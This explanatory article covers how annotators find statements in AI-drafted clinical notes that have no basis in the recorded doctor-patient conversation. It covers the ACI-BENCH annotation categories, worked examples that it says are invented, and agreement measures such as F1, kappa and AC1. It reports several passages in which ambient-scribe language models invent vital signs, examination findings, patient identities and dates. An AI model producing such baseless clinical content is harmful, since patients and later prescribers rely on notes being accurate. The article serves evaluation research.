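# Unsupported content in AI-generated clinical notes: how annotators identify statements with no basis in the doctor-patient conversation

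## How a recorded visit becomes a note, and what "unsupported" means

An ambient scribe is software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note from it. The doctor and patient talk as usual, and the draft appears shortly afterwards for the doctor to correct and sign. The technology spread quickly. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) puts its use at about 30% of physician practices and cites one large health system where more than 7,000 physicians used it in over 2.5 million visits within 14 months.

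Some drafts contain unsupported content, which means statements with no basis in the transcript, the written record of what people said in the visit. A draft might report a normal neck examination that nobody mentioned, a blood pressure that nobody read out, or the patient's agreement to a plan she never commented on. An unsupported statement can still be true, since a doctor can examine a neck without talking about it. Annotators (usually people with medical training, sometimes language models) find unsupported content by comparing the note with the transcript and marking what they cannot trace back to it.

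### From sound to signature

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes stages that commercial products broadly share. A microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop picks up voices and room noise, and the device converts the signal into numbers by measuring it thousands of times a second. Speech-recognition software turns the numbers into a probable sequence of words. Further processing may group the speech by speaker and label each speaker as clinician, patient or someone else. A language model then receives the transcript and formatting instructions and generates the note piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. The clinician reviews, edits and signs the draft.

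*Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe on pediatric provider documentation* covers children's clinics where clinicians recorded visits on their own smartphones after families consented aloud. The encrypted recording went to cloud servers, which transcribed it and drafted a note. The clinician then opened the patient's electronic record and the vendor's web page, and edited the draft.

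Each stage works only from the output of the previous one, so early mistakes carry over into later stages. If the software assigns a sentence to the wrong speaker, the doctor's question about a symptom can end up in the note as the patient's complaint. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that speech recognition often drops or garbles "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can be a speaker's entire answer to a yes-or-no question.

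The drafting stage leaves the most room for additions. Clinicians and vendors commonly set up templates with fixed headings. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a drafting prompt that includes sample notes with headings for physical examination, results and vital signs. If nobody said anything that belongs under a heading, the model can still fill it with plausible text. Kuhn lists overconfident completion of familiar clinical patterns as one of the known faults of this stage.

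Clinicians are responsible for the notes they sign, but how much they edit the drafts varies a great deal. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot in 2024 with 31 volunteer physicians. The median note had 9% of its drafted words changed, and of the 960 notes with editing data, physicians left 14.9% unedited. These figures don't show whether physicians read the unedited notes closely and found them correct or signed them after a quick look.

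### The parts of a note

Most clinical notes follow some version of the SOAP format, named for its four parts: subjective, objective, assessment and plan. No universal standard exists, and the same fact can sit under different headings in different clinics. Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *ACI-BENCH*, a public collection of role-played visits with notes, use a division that suits the comparison with a transcript, because it splits the objective part in two:

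- **Subjective history:** why the patient came, how the problem developed, and the relevant past.
- **Examination:** what the clinician found on the patient's body that day.
- **Results:** laboratory tests and imaging from before the visit.
- **Assessment and plan:** the diagnosis, and the tests and treatments to come.

The history depends most on speech, since it consists largely of what the patient tells the doctor. The examination and results depend on it least, because doctors examine with eyes, hands and instruments, and laboratory values reach the note through the record system whether or not anyone reads them out. The assessment and plan falls in between, because doctors usually tell patients what will happen next but often leave out why. *Personalized Clinical Note Generation from Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2024), which drew on 24,688 recorded visits with notes by human scribes,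 makes the same division and reports that the examination and plan sections of those notes often held information that nobody had mentioned.

Clinicians seem to use the software accordingly. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 200 notes at a hospital system where clinicians could choose which drafted sections to insert. The sample contained 149 history sections and 135 assessment-and-plan sections, but only 18 examination sections and 12 results sections.

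Notes written by people also contain a good deal that was never said in the conversation. In *Towards Automating Medical Scribing*, Yim and Yetisgen (2021) had annotators link each note sentence from 500 real visits to the transcript sentences behind it. On average, 58% of a note received some label, but this includes the 16% labeled only as a template's default text, such as "skin: intact". Roughly four in ten note sentences were therefore linked to something said in the visit, though the rest include headings and blank lines as well as laboratory values and medication lists.

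Rehabilitation is probably an extreme case. Hossain and colleagues split therapists' notes from 45 sessions into 862 claims, each a single checkable statement, and had five language models vote on whether the transcript supported each one. The models judged 475 claims (55%) unsupported. Therapists see how a patient walks and feel how much help the patient needs to move from bed to chair, but they rarely say these things aloud.

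### Unsupported, false, contradicted or missing

In an invented visit, a woman tells her doctor that her right shoulder has hurt for three weeks, since she painted a ceiling, and that the pain wakes her when she rolls onto that side. She says she takes ibuprofen most evenings but it upsets her stomach. The doctor asks about numbness in the hand, and she says no. He asks her to raise the arm. She stops at shoulder height and says it catches there. He feels her neck without comment, then says he would like a scan of the shoulder. The software then produces a five-line note.

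| Line in the note | Basis in the transcript | What happened in the room | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Right shoulder pain for three weeks, worse when lying on it | The patient's account, in other words | As written | Supported |
| 2. Likely rotator cuff strain | Ceiling painting and pain on raising the arm, but no diagnosis | The doctor suspected this injury to the shoulder's tendons | Inference |
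| 3. Neck supple, not tender | None | The doctor felt the neck and found it normal | Unsupported and true |
| 4. Blood pressure 128/76 | None | Nobody measured it | Unsupported and false |
| 5. Reports numbness in the right hand | The patient's "no" | She had no numbness | Contradiction |

An annotator with only the transcript has to treat lines 3 and 4 alike, because the information in the third column that separates them isn't in any transcript. Line 5 is a contradiction because it conflicts with something in the transcript, while lines 3 and 4 do not. The note also leaves out that ibuprofen upsets the patient's stomach, a fact the next prescriber would want. This is an omission, so it has no line.

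A statement can be supported by the transcript and still be false. O'Kane and colleagues describe a test of speech recognition on orthodontic dictation in which the software transcribed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day as at least ten minutes. A note that repeated this error would match its transcript but seriously misstate the instruction.

There is some direct evidence that unsupported text can be right. Hossain and colleagues checked how many of the therapists' claims also appeared in drafts that language models had generated from the transcript alone. One model's drafts contained 64.1% of the claims that the transcript supported and 17.3% of those it did not. Part of the 17.3% must come from mistakes in the voting, because the figure fell to 7.6% when the researchers kept only the claims on which all five voting models agreed. The rest looks like good guessing,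 with the model generating what therapists typically write and sometimes matching what the therapist had written.

Line 2 causes the most argument. Nobody named a diagnosis, yet many clinicians would draw that conclusion from what the patient told the doctor. A strict standard counts a statement as supported only if it repeats or paraphrases what somebody said, so line 2 fails. An inference-tolerant standard also accepts reasonable clinical inferences, so line 2 passes. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue for the tolerant standard, saying that a note is an interpretation and that a model penalised for every inference will produce notes of little clinical use. They work for Augnito, a vendor, and so have an interest in the more forgiving count, but their argument has force because clinicians do write working diagnoses they never spoke. However,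 two clinicians can disagree about whether the same inference is reasonable.

Vachhani and colleagues set out five tiers: direct statement, paraphrase, inference, "speculated overreach" and contradiction. Even these tiers can overlap. Their example of overreach is a note that lists a family history of diabetes for a patient who reported no family history, which is a contradiction by the definitions above.

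The common word "hallucination" does not distinguish these cases. Vachhani and colleagues use it for contradictions as well as baseless statements. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians whether a draft contained information that was both undiscussed and inaccurate, which the physicians could tell because they had been in the room. By that definition, line 4 would count and line 3 would not. The review prompt in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of automated note checking, uses "fabricated" only for content that is absent from the transcript and "cannot be reasonably inferred from context", so whether lines 3 and 4 are true does not matter.

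### Legitimate sources outside the conversation

A sentence that a clinician writes may have no match in the transcript but still have a legitimate source. It may come from the patient's record, which holds earlier results, medication lists and dates, or from an examination the clinician did in silence. It may give reasoning the clinician didn't say aloud, such as the reason for a test or a diagnosis they considered and set aside. Many clinicians also insert stock phrases for normal findings or routine discussions, out of habit or from a template.

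Stock phrases are the least reliable of the four. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine emergency physicians in training through 180 patient encounters. Observation or audio confirmed only 53.2% of the body systems the physicians documented examining and 38.5% of the groups of symptoms they documented asking about. Some of the other exams and questions may have happened out of the observers' sight or hearing. Still, a stock phrase in a doctor's own note is weak evidence that the doctor did what it describes.

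Software has far fewer sources than the clinician. Some products may draw on the existing record while drafting, according to O'Kane and colleagues, but a scribe that works from audio has no access to a silent examination or an unspoken suspicion. If its draft reports a normal neck after a silent examination, the statement is based on what such notes usually contain, and it has no proper basis until a clinician who felt the neck confirms it. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial scribes no patient record, and some of the notes contained invented patient identities and dates.

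Some clinicians have adapted by talking more. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, and several said they now name the body part a patient points at or describe an examination as they perform it. The transcript then includes these findings, so an annotator can check them.

### Measuring whether annotators agree

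Because identifying unsupported statements depends heavily on judgement, researchers usually have more than one annotator mark some of the same material and then calculate inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which they marked the same things. Suppose a note has 50 sentences. Anna marks 10 as unsupported and Ben marks 8, including 6 that Anna also marked. Anna alone marked 4, Ben alone marked 2, and neither marked the other 38.

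Treat Anna's marks as the reference for a moment. Ben's precision is the share of his marks that she shares, 6 out of 8, or 0.75. His recall is the share of her marks that he found, 6 out of 10, or 0.60. F1 combines the two into one number by taking their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either is low:

F1 = (2 × 6) / (2 × 6 + 4 + 2) = 12 / 18 ≈ 0.67

Swapping which annotator is treated as the reference exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, so F1 is convenient when neither annotator is the authority. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a comparison of agreement statistics, points out that F1 also ignores everything both annotators left unmarked. This is mostly an advantage for unsupported text, because long stretches of supported sentences cannot inflate the score.

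Chance-corrected coefficients do count the unmarked sentences, and then subtract the agreement that two people would reach by luck. Anna and Ben made the same decision on 44 of 50 sentences, or 0.88. If she marked a random 20% of sentences and he a random 16%, they would both mark about 3% and both pass over about 67%, so they would agree on 0.704 of the sentences with no shared judgement at all. Cohen's kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible above chance:

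kappa = (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. AC1, a similar coefficient, estimates chance agreement differently. It uses the average marking rate, here 18%, to calculate chance agreement as 2 × 0.18 × 0.82, or about 0.295, which gives an AC1 of 0.83. The same marks on the same note therefore score 0.59, 0.67 or 0.83 depending on the formula, and the gap between kappa and AC1 tends to widen when annotators are looking for something rare.

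Researchers also use precision and recall to score software against a reference note, which they treat as the correct answer. Low precision is easy to misread here, because a statement missing from the reference note may still have a basis in the conversation. When Hossain and colleagues added missing material to machine-drafted therapy notes, precision against the therapists' short notes fell. But a language model checked the 4,703 added claims and found support in the transcript for 75% of them, including some that the therapists had not written down.

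## How the ACI-BENCH annotators marked unsupported text

Before Yim and colleagues released ACI-BENCH in 2023, they had annotators compare its notes with the transcripts and mark text that had no basis in what people said. A program then deleted the marked text. Yim and colleagues published examples of the marked text, in seven categories, and of unsupported text that the annotators left in on purpose.

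The corpus contains 207 visits: 67 for training drafting systems, 20 for adjusting them, and 120 for testing them against the reference notes. If a reference note contains a blood pressure that nobody read out during the visit, a system that receives only the transcript can match it only by chance.

### Demonstration visits with imaginary records

The patients in ACI-BENCH are fictitious. Employees of Nuance, a speech-recognition company, created the visits. In 112 of them, a doctor and a volunteer without medical training acted from a list of symptoms. Medical experts created the transcripts of the other 95, drawing on their experience and on real visits. In 55 of those, the doctor can give spoken commands to a virtual assistant, for example to show the patient's diabetes labs. In the remaining 40, the doctor also talks to a scribe, either to introduce the patient before the visit or to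 dictate things like the examination and plan after it.

Some doctors in the acted conversations also stated their examination findings aloud. In one visit from *medical dialogs notes*, a copy of released transcripts and notes on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, a doctor examines a man who has trouble urinating. The doctor promises to call out the findings, then does so for the heart, lungs, abdomen and prostate. Doctors in ordinary practice often examine patients in silence, so their notes probably contain more examination text that an annotator cannot trace to the conversation.

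An automatic system drafted the notes, and experts such as medical scribes and physicians checked and rewrote them. The notes were originally for marketing demonstrations, so their creators made them more realistic by adding imaginary data from a patient record, which often had no basis in the conversation. The creators also worked under more time pressure and with less review than a research corpus would call for.

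ACI-BENCH provides examples of unsupported text, but it can't be used to estimate how often a model invents such text. People added much of it deliberately, and Yim and colleagues don't separate those additions from anything the drafting system made up. They also don't report how many spans the annotators marked, and the data files they describe contain transcripts and cleaned notes, with no record of the deletions.

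Note length gives a rough idea of how much the program removed. Yim and colleagues compared 20 ACI-BENCH visits with 163 real family-medicine visits. The examination section averaged 8 sentences in ACI-BENCH, compared with 19 in the real notes, and the whole note averaged 49 sentences, compared with 66. They cite the deletions as one reason their notes are shorter. But the assessment and plan was longer in ACI-BENCH, averaging 16 sentences to 11, so the two sets of notes also differ in other ways.

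### From written guidelines to a cleaned note

According to Yim and colleagues' preprint, lead author Wen-wai Yim wrote the annotation guidelines and supervised the annotators. Three co-authors advised on the guidelines. Four annotators with medical backgrounds then worked through the notes independently. They marked spans, so a mark could cover a whole line or only the last few words of a sentence.

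Marking spans within sentences matters because a program removed whatever the annotators marked. Suppose one sentence in a note mentions a scan the doctor ordered and a reason the doctor never gave. Annotators can mark only the reason. If they had to accept or reject the whole sentence, they would either lose the order or keep the unsupported reason.

Four annotators then corrected errors in the notes, such as inconsistent values, and fixed words that speech recognition had garbled. After the program had applied the changes, reviewers checked the visits again for spelling and formatting. Medical annotators also checked whether each symptom, test, diagnosis and treatment made medical sense. If they were unsure, they could search a private collection of more than three million clinical notes for the same item, and if they were still unsure, they asked a clinical expert. They discarded visits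 with severe problems, such as a urinary-infection drug for an upper respiratory infection.

None of these later checks searched again for unsupported text. An invented blood pressure of 124/82 has no spelling mistakes and is medically plausible, so it would pass if the first annotators had missed it. Other researchers have since found many errors in the cleaned notes. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026) reports hallucinations in 32 of 40 notes that clinicians rechecked. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports an audit of 45 notes that found an average of 7.1 material discrepancies per note, including omissions.

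Yim and colleagues did not print the guidelines in the journal article. Their README file for the released code and data gives the size of each part of the corpus and the licence, but mentions neither guidelines nor corrections. Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023) posted the data as a single compressed file, *aci-bench-corpus.zip*, on 8 July 2023, and the deposit page shows no later version. The journal article has no correction notice either. Anyone applying the same rule to other notes has to work it out mainly from 17 short examples in the article, ten of marked text and seven of unmarked text.

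### What the annotators marked

The table lists all ten examples of marked text, some shortened. Square brackets enclose the words the annotators marked, and the right-hand column gives the text that remains after the program deletes them.

| Category | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | [Blood Pressure: 124/82 mmHg] | Nothing |
| Dates | PSA 0.6 ng/mL[, 05/25/2021] | The test result |
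| Examination | [Constitutional: Well-developed, well-nourished, in no apparent distress] | Nothing |
| Examination | Neck: [Supple without thyromegaly or lymphadenopathy.] No carotid bruits appreciable. | The finding about bruits |
| Review of systems | [Denies ear pain, hearing loss, or discharge.] Endorses nasal congestion from allergies. | The congestion |
| Medication context | 1 tablet [by oral route] daily | The dose and frequency |
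| Medical reasoning | MRI of the right shoulder [to evaluate for a possible rotator cuff tear] | The scan |
| Medical reasoning | referred her to formal physical therapy [to strengthen her right shoulder] | The referral |
| Patient acquiescence | [All questions were answered.] | Nothing |
| Patient acquiescence | [The patient understands and agrees with the recommended medical treatment plan] | Nothing |

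Vital signs and dates are the simplest cases, because an annotator only has to check whether the number is in the transcript. Yim and colleagues acknowledge that record data is a critical part of real notes, but ACI-BENCH includes no records, so annotators could check a reading only against the conversation. In the date example, the annotators accepted the result of a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test and marked only the day. This category covers dates that nobody mentioned, even in part.

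Both examination examples describe normal findings. A doctor can see that a patient is well nourished and in no distress, and has little reason to tell her so. In the line about the neck, the annotators marked the statement that the neck was supple, with no enlarged thyroid or lymph nodes. They did not mark the absence of carotid bruits, which are sounds of disturbed blood flow in the neck arteries, presumably because the doctor had mentioned the arteries but not the other findings.

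Some remarks are too vague to support a finding. In another visit in *medical dialogs notes*, George, a landscaper, has numbness in his hand. The doctor listens to his heart and lungs and says only "okay that's good". The cleaned note contains no heart or lung findings. The annotators may have marked some as unsupported, or the original note may not have had any.

The review of systems lists the symptoms that the patient reports or denies, grouped by part of the body. A patient can deny a symptom, such as ear pain, only if someone mentions it.

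The annotators marked "by oral route" for deletion, which is very strict. Nearly all tablets are taken by mouth, so the phrase is almost certainly true, and a clinician would hardly notice it. The annotators evidently did not base their decision on whether a statement was likely to be true.

The annotators also came close to the strict standard in the examples of medical reasoning. In each, the conversation supports the doctor's order but not the reason given for it, and the annotators marked the reason. An inference-tolerant standard would probably accept that physical therapy for a shoulder aims to strengthen it, since few clinicians would question that. It might also accept the suspected rotator cuff tear, depending on what the patient had described.

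The annotators may not have applied this standard consistently. George's cleaned note includes a recommendation for a wrist splint "to provide increased support", although his doctor said only that the splint should help. The annotators may have accepted this as a paraphrase or missed it.

Patient acquiescence covers statements that the patient understood, agreed or had no more questions. The annotators did not mark every such statement. The note for the man who has trouble urinating keeps the table's sentence about understanding and agreeing word for word. He says "sounds good" during the visit and answers "nope" when the doctor asks if he has questions, so the sentence has at least some basis. George's note also keeps a line about his agreement, and he had called the plan "a good first start". A program that searched for stock phrases without checking the transcripts would have deleted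 these lines along with the unsupported ones.

### What they left in place

The guidelines also covered text that had no basis in the conversation but that the annotators were not to mark. Yim and colleagues give one reason for all of it, that removal would damage the note's quality or meaning. Here the brackets enclose unsupported words that stayed in:

- **The year, if somebody mentioned only the month:** 03/[2022]
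- **Finer detail about a problem, test or treatment:** diabetes [type II]; [3 views] of the shoulder; MRI [of the head]
- **Units of measurement:** 25 [mg/dl]
- **The patient's name and age:** [John Smith] is a [53]-year-old male
- **Other people's names and qualifications:** Jane [Smith, PA-C], where the letters stand for a certified physician assistant

The preprint has brackets around the age, but the journal article does not. This looks like a typesetting slip, because the category is "patient name/age" in both. The released notes are consistent with this. George's doctor greets him by his first name and nobody mentions his surname or age, but he appears in the note as George Lewis, 57.

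The annotators marked only some of the details that were absent from the conversation. Nobody said that the tablet was "by oral route" or that the MRI was "of the head", but they marked the first and left the second. A pharmacist can fill the prescription without the route, whereas an order for an MRI is not much use without a body part. The annotators were therefore judging what a reader needs, as well as checking the transcript.

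The exceptions differ a good deal in clinical importance. Adding a unit changes little when only one makes sense for the test. The type of diabetes affects treatment, and a drafting system that guessed it could guess wrong. In *medical dialogs notes*, a doctor mentions a foot x-ray for a patient with a foot ulcer, and the note adds "3 views". The doctor also orders a test of the wound's blood supply, which the note records as a venous ultrasound. The annotators may have left this detail in as harmless, or they may have missed it. A venous ultrasound is also an odd choice because it examines veins, not the arteries that supply the wound with blood.

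Unmarked text in ACI-BENCH is therefore not always supported by the transcript. A program trained on the cleaned notes to recognize supported text would also learn to accept surnames, ages and types of diabetes that the transcript doesn't mention.

### What an agreement of 0.85 means

Yim and colleagues report a "partial span overlap agreement" of 0.85 F1 among the four annotators. Partial overlap normally means that two marks count as a match if they share some text, even if they start or end at different words. Yim and colleagues give no formula, so the following calculation only illustrates how such a score can work.

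Anna and Ben each check the same four lines of an invented note. The numbers in parentheses count the words in each mark.

| Line in the note | Anna's mark | Ben's mark | Words in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck: supple, not tender | "supple, not tender" (3) | The whole line (4) | 3 |
| Blood pressure 128/76 | The whole line (3) | The whole line (3) | 3 |
| MRI of the right shoulder to look for a rotator cuff tear | "to look for a rotator cuff tear" (7) | "rotator cuff tear" (3) | 3 |
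| She agrees with the plan | The whole line (5) | None | 0 |

Anna has marked four spans and Ben three. Each of Ben's spans overlaps one of Anna's, which leaves one span that only Anna marked and none that only Ben marked:

F1 with partial overlap = (2 × 3) / (2 × 3 + 1 + 0) = 6 / 7 ≈ 0.86

If a match required identical boundaries, only the blood pressure would qualify. Anna would then have three unmatched spans and Ben two:

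F1 with exact boundaries = (2 × 1) / (2 × 1 + 3 + 2) = 2 / 7 ≈ 0.29

A third method compares words instead of spans. Anna marked 18 words and Ben 10, with 9 in common:

F1 by words = (2 × 9) / (2 × 9 + 9 + 1) = 18 / 28 ≈ 0.64

A score of 0.85 with partial overlap is good evidence that the annotators usually noticed the same places, but much weaker evidence that they would have cut the same words. The exact words mattered because a program deleted the marked words. Anna's marks would reduce the third line to "MRI of the right shoulder". Ben's would leave "MRI of the right shoulder to look for a", which someone would have to repair by hand.

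The single agreement figure also covers every category of unsupported text. Two people can probably agree more easily on whether a blood pressure was mentioned than on whether the conversation implied a reason for a scan. Much of the unsupported text in these notes was imaginary record data, so annotators might agree less often on drafts in which a model has added plausible reasons and findings.

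Yim and colleagues do not explain whether 0.85 is an average over the six possible pairs among the four annotators, how many notes more than one person marked, or whose marks the program followed when annotators disagreed. In the invented note, the program would remove the sentence about the patient's agreement if it followed Anna's marks, but not if it followed Ben's.

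## Other ways to mark a note against its transcript, and how well annotators agree

The ACI-BENCH annotators decided only whether to mark each piece of text for deletion. Other researchers have asked annotators to link note sentences to their sources, sort unsupported text into types, or judge one claim at a time. Annotators agree far more often on some of these decisions than on others.

### Linking sentences to the conversation

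An alignment is a recorded link between a note sentence and the transcript sentences it came from. Yim, Yetisgen and colleagues aligned 66 mock visits in *Alignment Annotation for Clinic Visit Dialogue to Clinical Note Sentence Language Generation* (2020). Augmedix, a medical scribe company, had created the visits for training. The average visit had 174 transcript sentences and 48 note sentences. For each note sentence, the annotators selected the transcript lines it came from and tagged the link, for example as a statement or as a question with its answer.

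Some tags covered text with little or no basis in the conversation. Scribes often start from a template with default text. If the conversation suggested that a default was correct, the annotators tagged it as inferred from the dialogue. For instance, if a doctor said "let me listen to your lungs" and mentioned nothing abnormal, the annotators could accept the default finding of clear lungs. Otherwise they tagged the default as coming from outside the dialogue. They added the tag "incomplete" if they could trace only part of a sentence to the conversation, and they left a sentence unlinked if it depended entirely on outside information such as laboratory results.

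The ACI-BENCH annotators would probably have marked the clear lungs for deletion, because the doctor announced an examination but never gave a result.

Yim and colleagues' annotators labeled 81% of the note sentences in the mock visits, including about 12% that had only the tag for outside text. The share was 58% in the real visits that Yim and Yetisgen aligned a year later, so the mock notes evidently followed the conversation much more closely. In both studies, the unlabeled sentences include section headings, so they cannot all be counted as unsupported statements.

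A linked sentence can also contain unsupported words. In one mock visit, a patient lying down for an abdominal examination mentions "a couple of moles here", and the doctor remarks on their "nice and symmetrical homogenous color". The note describes the moles as symmetrical, homogeneous in color "and non-raised". Yim and colleagues show this sentence linked to three transcript lines, but nobody says in those lines that the moles were flat. The example has no "incomplete" tag, so the alignment record doesn't distinguish it from other sentences with a source.

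An annotator who marked spans would catch the problem by marking only "and non-raised". But span marks don't record why the annotator accepted the rest. A colleague who doubted the word "symmetrical" would have to search the transcript again, whereas the alignment shows which of the doctor's remarks supports it.

Links also let annotators avoid deciding whether the evidence is good enough. Another sentence in the same note describes the patient as "married with two adult sons". The annotators linked it to lines in which he says "we" visit "our boys" and explains where each son lives, but none of those lines mentions a marriage. An annotator applying a strict standard would have to mark "married" as unsupported, while one who allows inference might accept it.

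To measure agreement, the researchers had three annotators align the same ten visits. Pairs of annotators had F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.78 for choosing the same transcript lines, regardless of tags, and 0.36 to 0.53 when a match also required the same tags and grouping.

Agreement was far lower on the tags that come closest to marking whether the conversation supports a statement. For text inferred from the dialogue, the three pairs scored 0.06, 0.07 and 0.26. For "incomplete", two pairs scored zero and the third scored 0.29. These scores are rough, because ten visits would contain only about 15 to 20 sentences with each tag. Yim and colleagues deliberately kept the rules for inferred text loose because they mainly wanted to identify template text. More detailed rules might have raised agreement. Still, the annotators were much better at finding the relevant part of the conversation than at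 agreeing on what it implied.

Annotators can agree about the facts and still have low agreement on links. One note sentence describes a woman who has milk, yogurt and cheese daily but takes no calcium or vitamin D. She mentions milk and yogurt several times, and the annotators linked the sentence to different mentions. Two of them marked the sentence as incomplete and one did not. Their F1 scores for this sentence ranged from 0.15 to 0.77. Yim and colleagues argue that different links can be equally correct. This is plausible for the mentions of yogurt but less so for the "incomplete" tag, because the conversation either covers the whole sentence or it doesn't.

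### Sorting unsupported spans into types

*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses eleven labels for marking spans in summaries that explain a hospital stay to the patient. The annotators had no transcript and compared each summary with the "brief hospital course", a section of the hospital record in which a doctor describes the stay for other professionals.

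Nine of the labels were for unsupported facts, such as conditions, procedures, times and locations. One of the nine, "unsupported word", was a general label for small additions, such as "mild" before "pneumonia" when the record gave no severity. The other two labels were for contradicted facts and incorrect facts. The annotators accepted general medical advice, such as a reminder to take medications as prescribed, even if the record did not mention it.

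The annotators were two sixth-year medical students who worked in a hospital and were also co-authors. After practicing on twelve examples, they independently labeled 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by language models, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

The final count was 286 marks in the doctors' summaries and 114 in the generated ones. Doctors could draw on the rest of the record and on conversations with the patient, while the annotators saw only one section, so the higher count does not mean that the doctors made more mistakes. Hegselmann and colleagues say that such marks in doctors' summaries usually shouldn't count as errors.

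Sorting the marks by type gives information that the ACI-BENCH design does not record. Only 15 of the 286 marks in the doctors' summaries and 7 of the 114 in the generated ones were contradictions. Nearly all the rest were statements for which the annotators found no basis. "Unsupported word" was the most common label in both sets, with 76 marks in the doctors' summaries and 44 in the generated ones. Unsupported times accounted for 35 marks in the doctors' summaries but only 2 in the generated ones.

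The two annotators often noticed different things. The final set averaged 2.86 marks per doctor-written summary, and both annotators had independently found 1.55 of them, or 54%. In the generated summaries, both had found 59% of the marks but had chosen the same type for only 56% of those, so they had agreed on both the place and the type for about a third of the marks.

These percentages look much worse than the F1 of 0.85 for ACI-BENCH, but part of the gap comes from the arithmetic. If the final set included every mark that either annotator had made, then sharing 59% of them would correspond to an F1 of about 0.74:

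F1 = (2 × 0.59) / (1 + 0.59) ≈ 0.74

The same calculation gives about 0.70 for the doctors' summaries. The remaining difference could come from the material, the annotators or the rules for what counts as a match.

The work was also slow. Each annotator spent 30 hours labeling the doctors' summaries, or 18 minutes per summary, and another 6 hours reaching agreement. The generated summaries took less time, 20 hours plus 4 for agreement, partly because they covered only 20 different hospital stays. The researchers had chosen records of no more than 4,000 characters to keep the task manageable. A visit transcript can easily be longer, and the relevant remarks may be scattered across it.

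### Judging whole sentences or single claims

Annotators can also give each sentence a single label. Fox and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, as the largest sentence-level annotation of notes written by language models. Fifty doctors labeled 12,999 note sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them (about 191) and omissions in 3.45% of the transcript sentences. Fox and colleagues note that people affiliated with a vendor did the work.

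The two percentages don't show whether hallucinations or omissions were more common, because the hallucination rate is a share of note sentences and the omission rate is a share of transcript sentences. A transcript usually has far more sentences than its note. At the 1.47% rate, a 50-sentence note would have about 0.7 hallucinated sentences on average, which may be more than the percentage suggests.

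Sentence labels are simple to count, but a single label has to cover everything in the sentence. If the annotator objected to "non-raised", the description of the moles would count as one hallucinated sentence, the same as a sentence that a model had invented entirely. If the annotator decided that the description was mostly right, the unsupported detail would not be counted.

One way to avoid this is to split the text into claims. The sentence about the moles might become four claims: the moles are on the abdomen, they are symmetrical, they have an even color, and they are not raised. An annotator could then accept the first three and reject the last.

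Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, compared claims with whole sentences to test software that checks text against a patient's record. For each of 100 patients, they took two summaries of a hospital stay, one by a doctor and one by a language model, and extracted 9,108 claims and 4,182 sentences in total. Three clinicians from a group of 25 judged each item against the patient's other clinical notes. The group spent 1,618 hours on the task, or about two and a half minutes per judgment.

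The clinicians could label a claim "supported", "not supported" (the record contradicted it or supported only part of it) or "not addressed" (the record didn't mention it). In the invented shoulder visit, the blood pressure that nobody read out would be "not addressed", and the numbness that the patient denied would be "not supported".

The table gives their chance-corrected agreement as AC1.

| Text | All items | Items that at least one clinician called "not supported" |
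|---|---|---|
| Language model's summaries, single claims | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Language model's summaries, whole sentences | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Doctors' summaries, single claims | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Doctors' summaries, whole sentences | 0.52 | 0.00 |

Agreement was higher on claims than on sentences, as one would expect if a sentence can be partly right. It was also higher on the language model's summaries than on the doctors'. The model had worked from the same notes that the clinicians checked the summaries against, so most of its claims had clear support. The doctors had used information from elsewhere, and their summaries contained much more that the clinicians couldn't find in the notes.

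The scores in the right-hand column are partly a result of how Chung and colleagues selected the items. They included only items that at least one clinician called "not supported", which excludes those that all three accepted, the easiest to agree on. Items that all three called "not supported" were kept, but there seem to have been few of these. Raw agreement among the selected items was between 31% and 34%. If that is the share of pairs of clinicians who chose the same label, then on a typical item two clinicians agreed and the third differed. All three chose different labels for 478 items. From these figures, one can estimate that the clinicians were unanimous on fewer than one in ten of the 3,402 items that anyone called "not supported".

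Some of these disagreements were probably less serious than they look. A clinician who chooses "not supported" and one who chooses "not addressed" both think the record doesn't fully back the claim, but they differ on whether the record conflicts with the claim, partly supports it or doesn't mention it.

Chung and colleagues settled most disagreements by majority vote. The 478 items without a majority went to two more physicians, who discussed the item with a third if they disagreed. Every item gets a final label this way, but a label that won by two votes to one counts the same as a unanimous one. Hegselmann and colleagues' discussions had a similar effect, since the final set could mix marks that only one annotator had noticed with marks that both had found.

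Splitting text into claims can also introduce errors. According to one summary, several tests, including an ultrasound of the heart, showed no sign of heart or lung disease or of an infection around the eye. The language model that extracted the claims turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound showed no eye infection, which makes no medical sense and is not what the summary meant. An annotator's judgment of that claim would reflect the extraction as much as the summary.

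Some claims are still too large for a single label. Chung and colleagues give the example "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock", where the record shows that doctors inserted the breathing tube for a procedure. The label "not supported" applies to the whole claim even though only the reason is wrong, whereas an ACI-BENCH annotator could mark the reason alone.

### Checking errors that someone else has flagged

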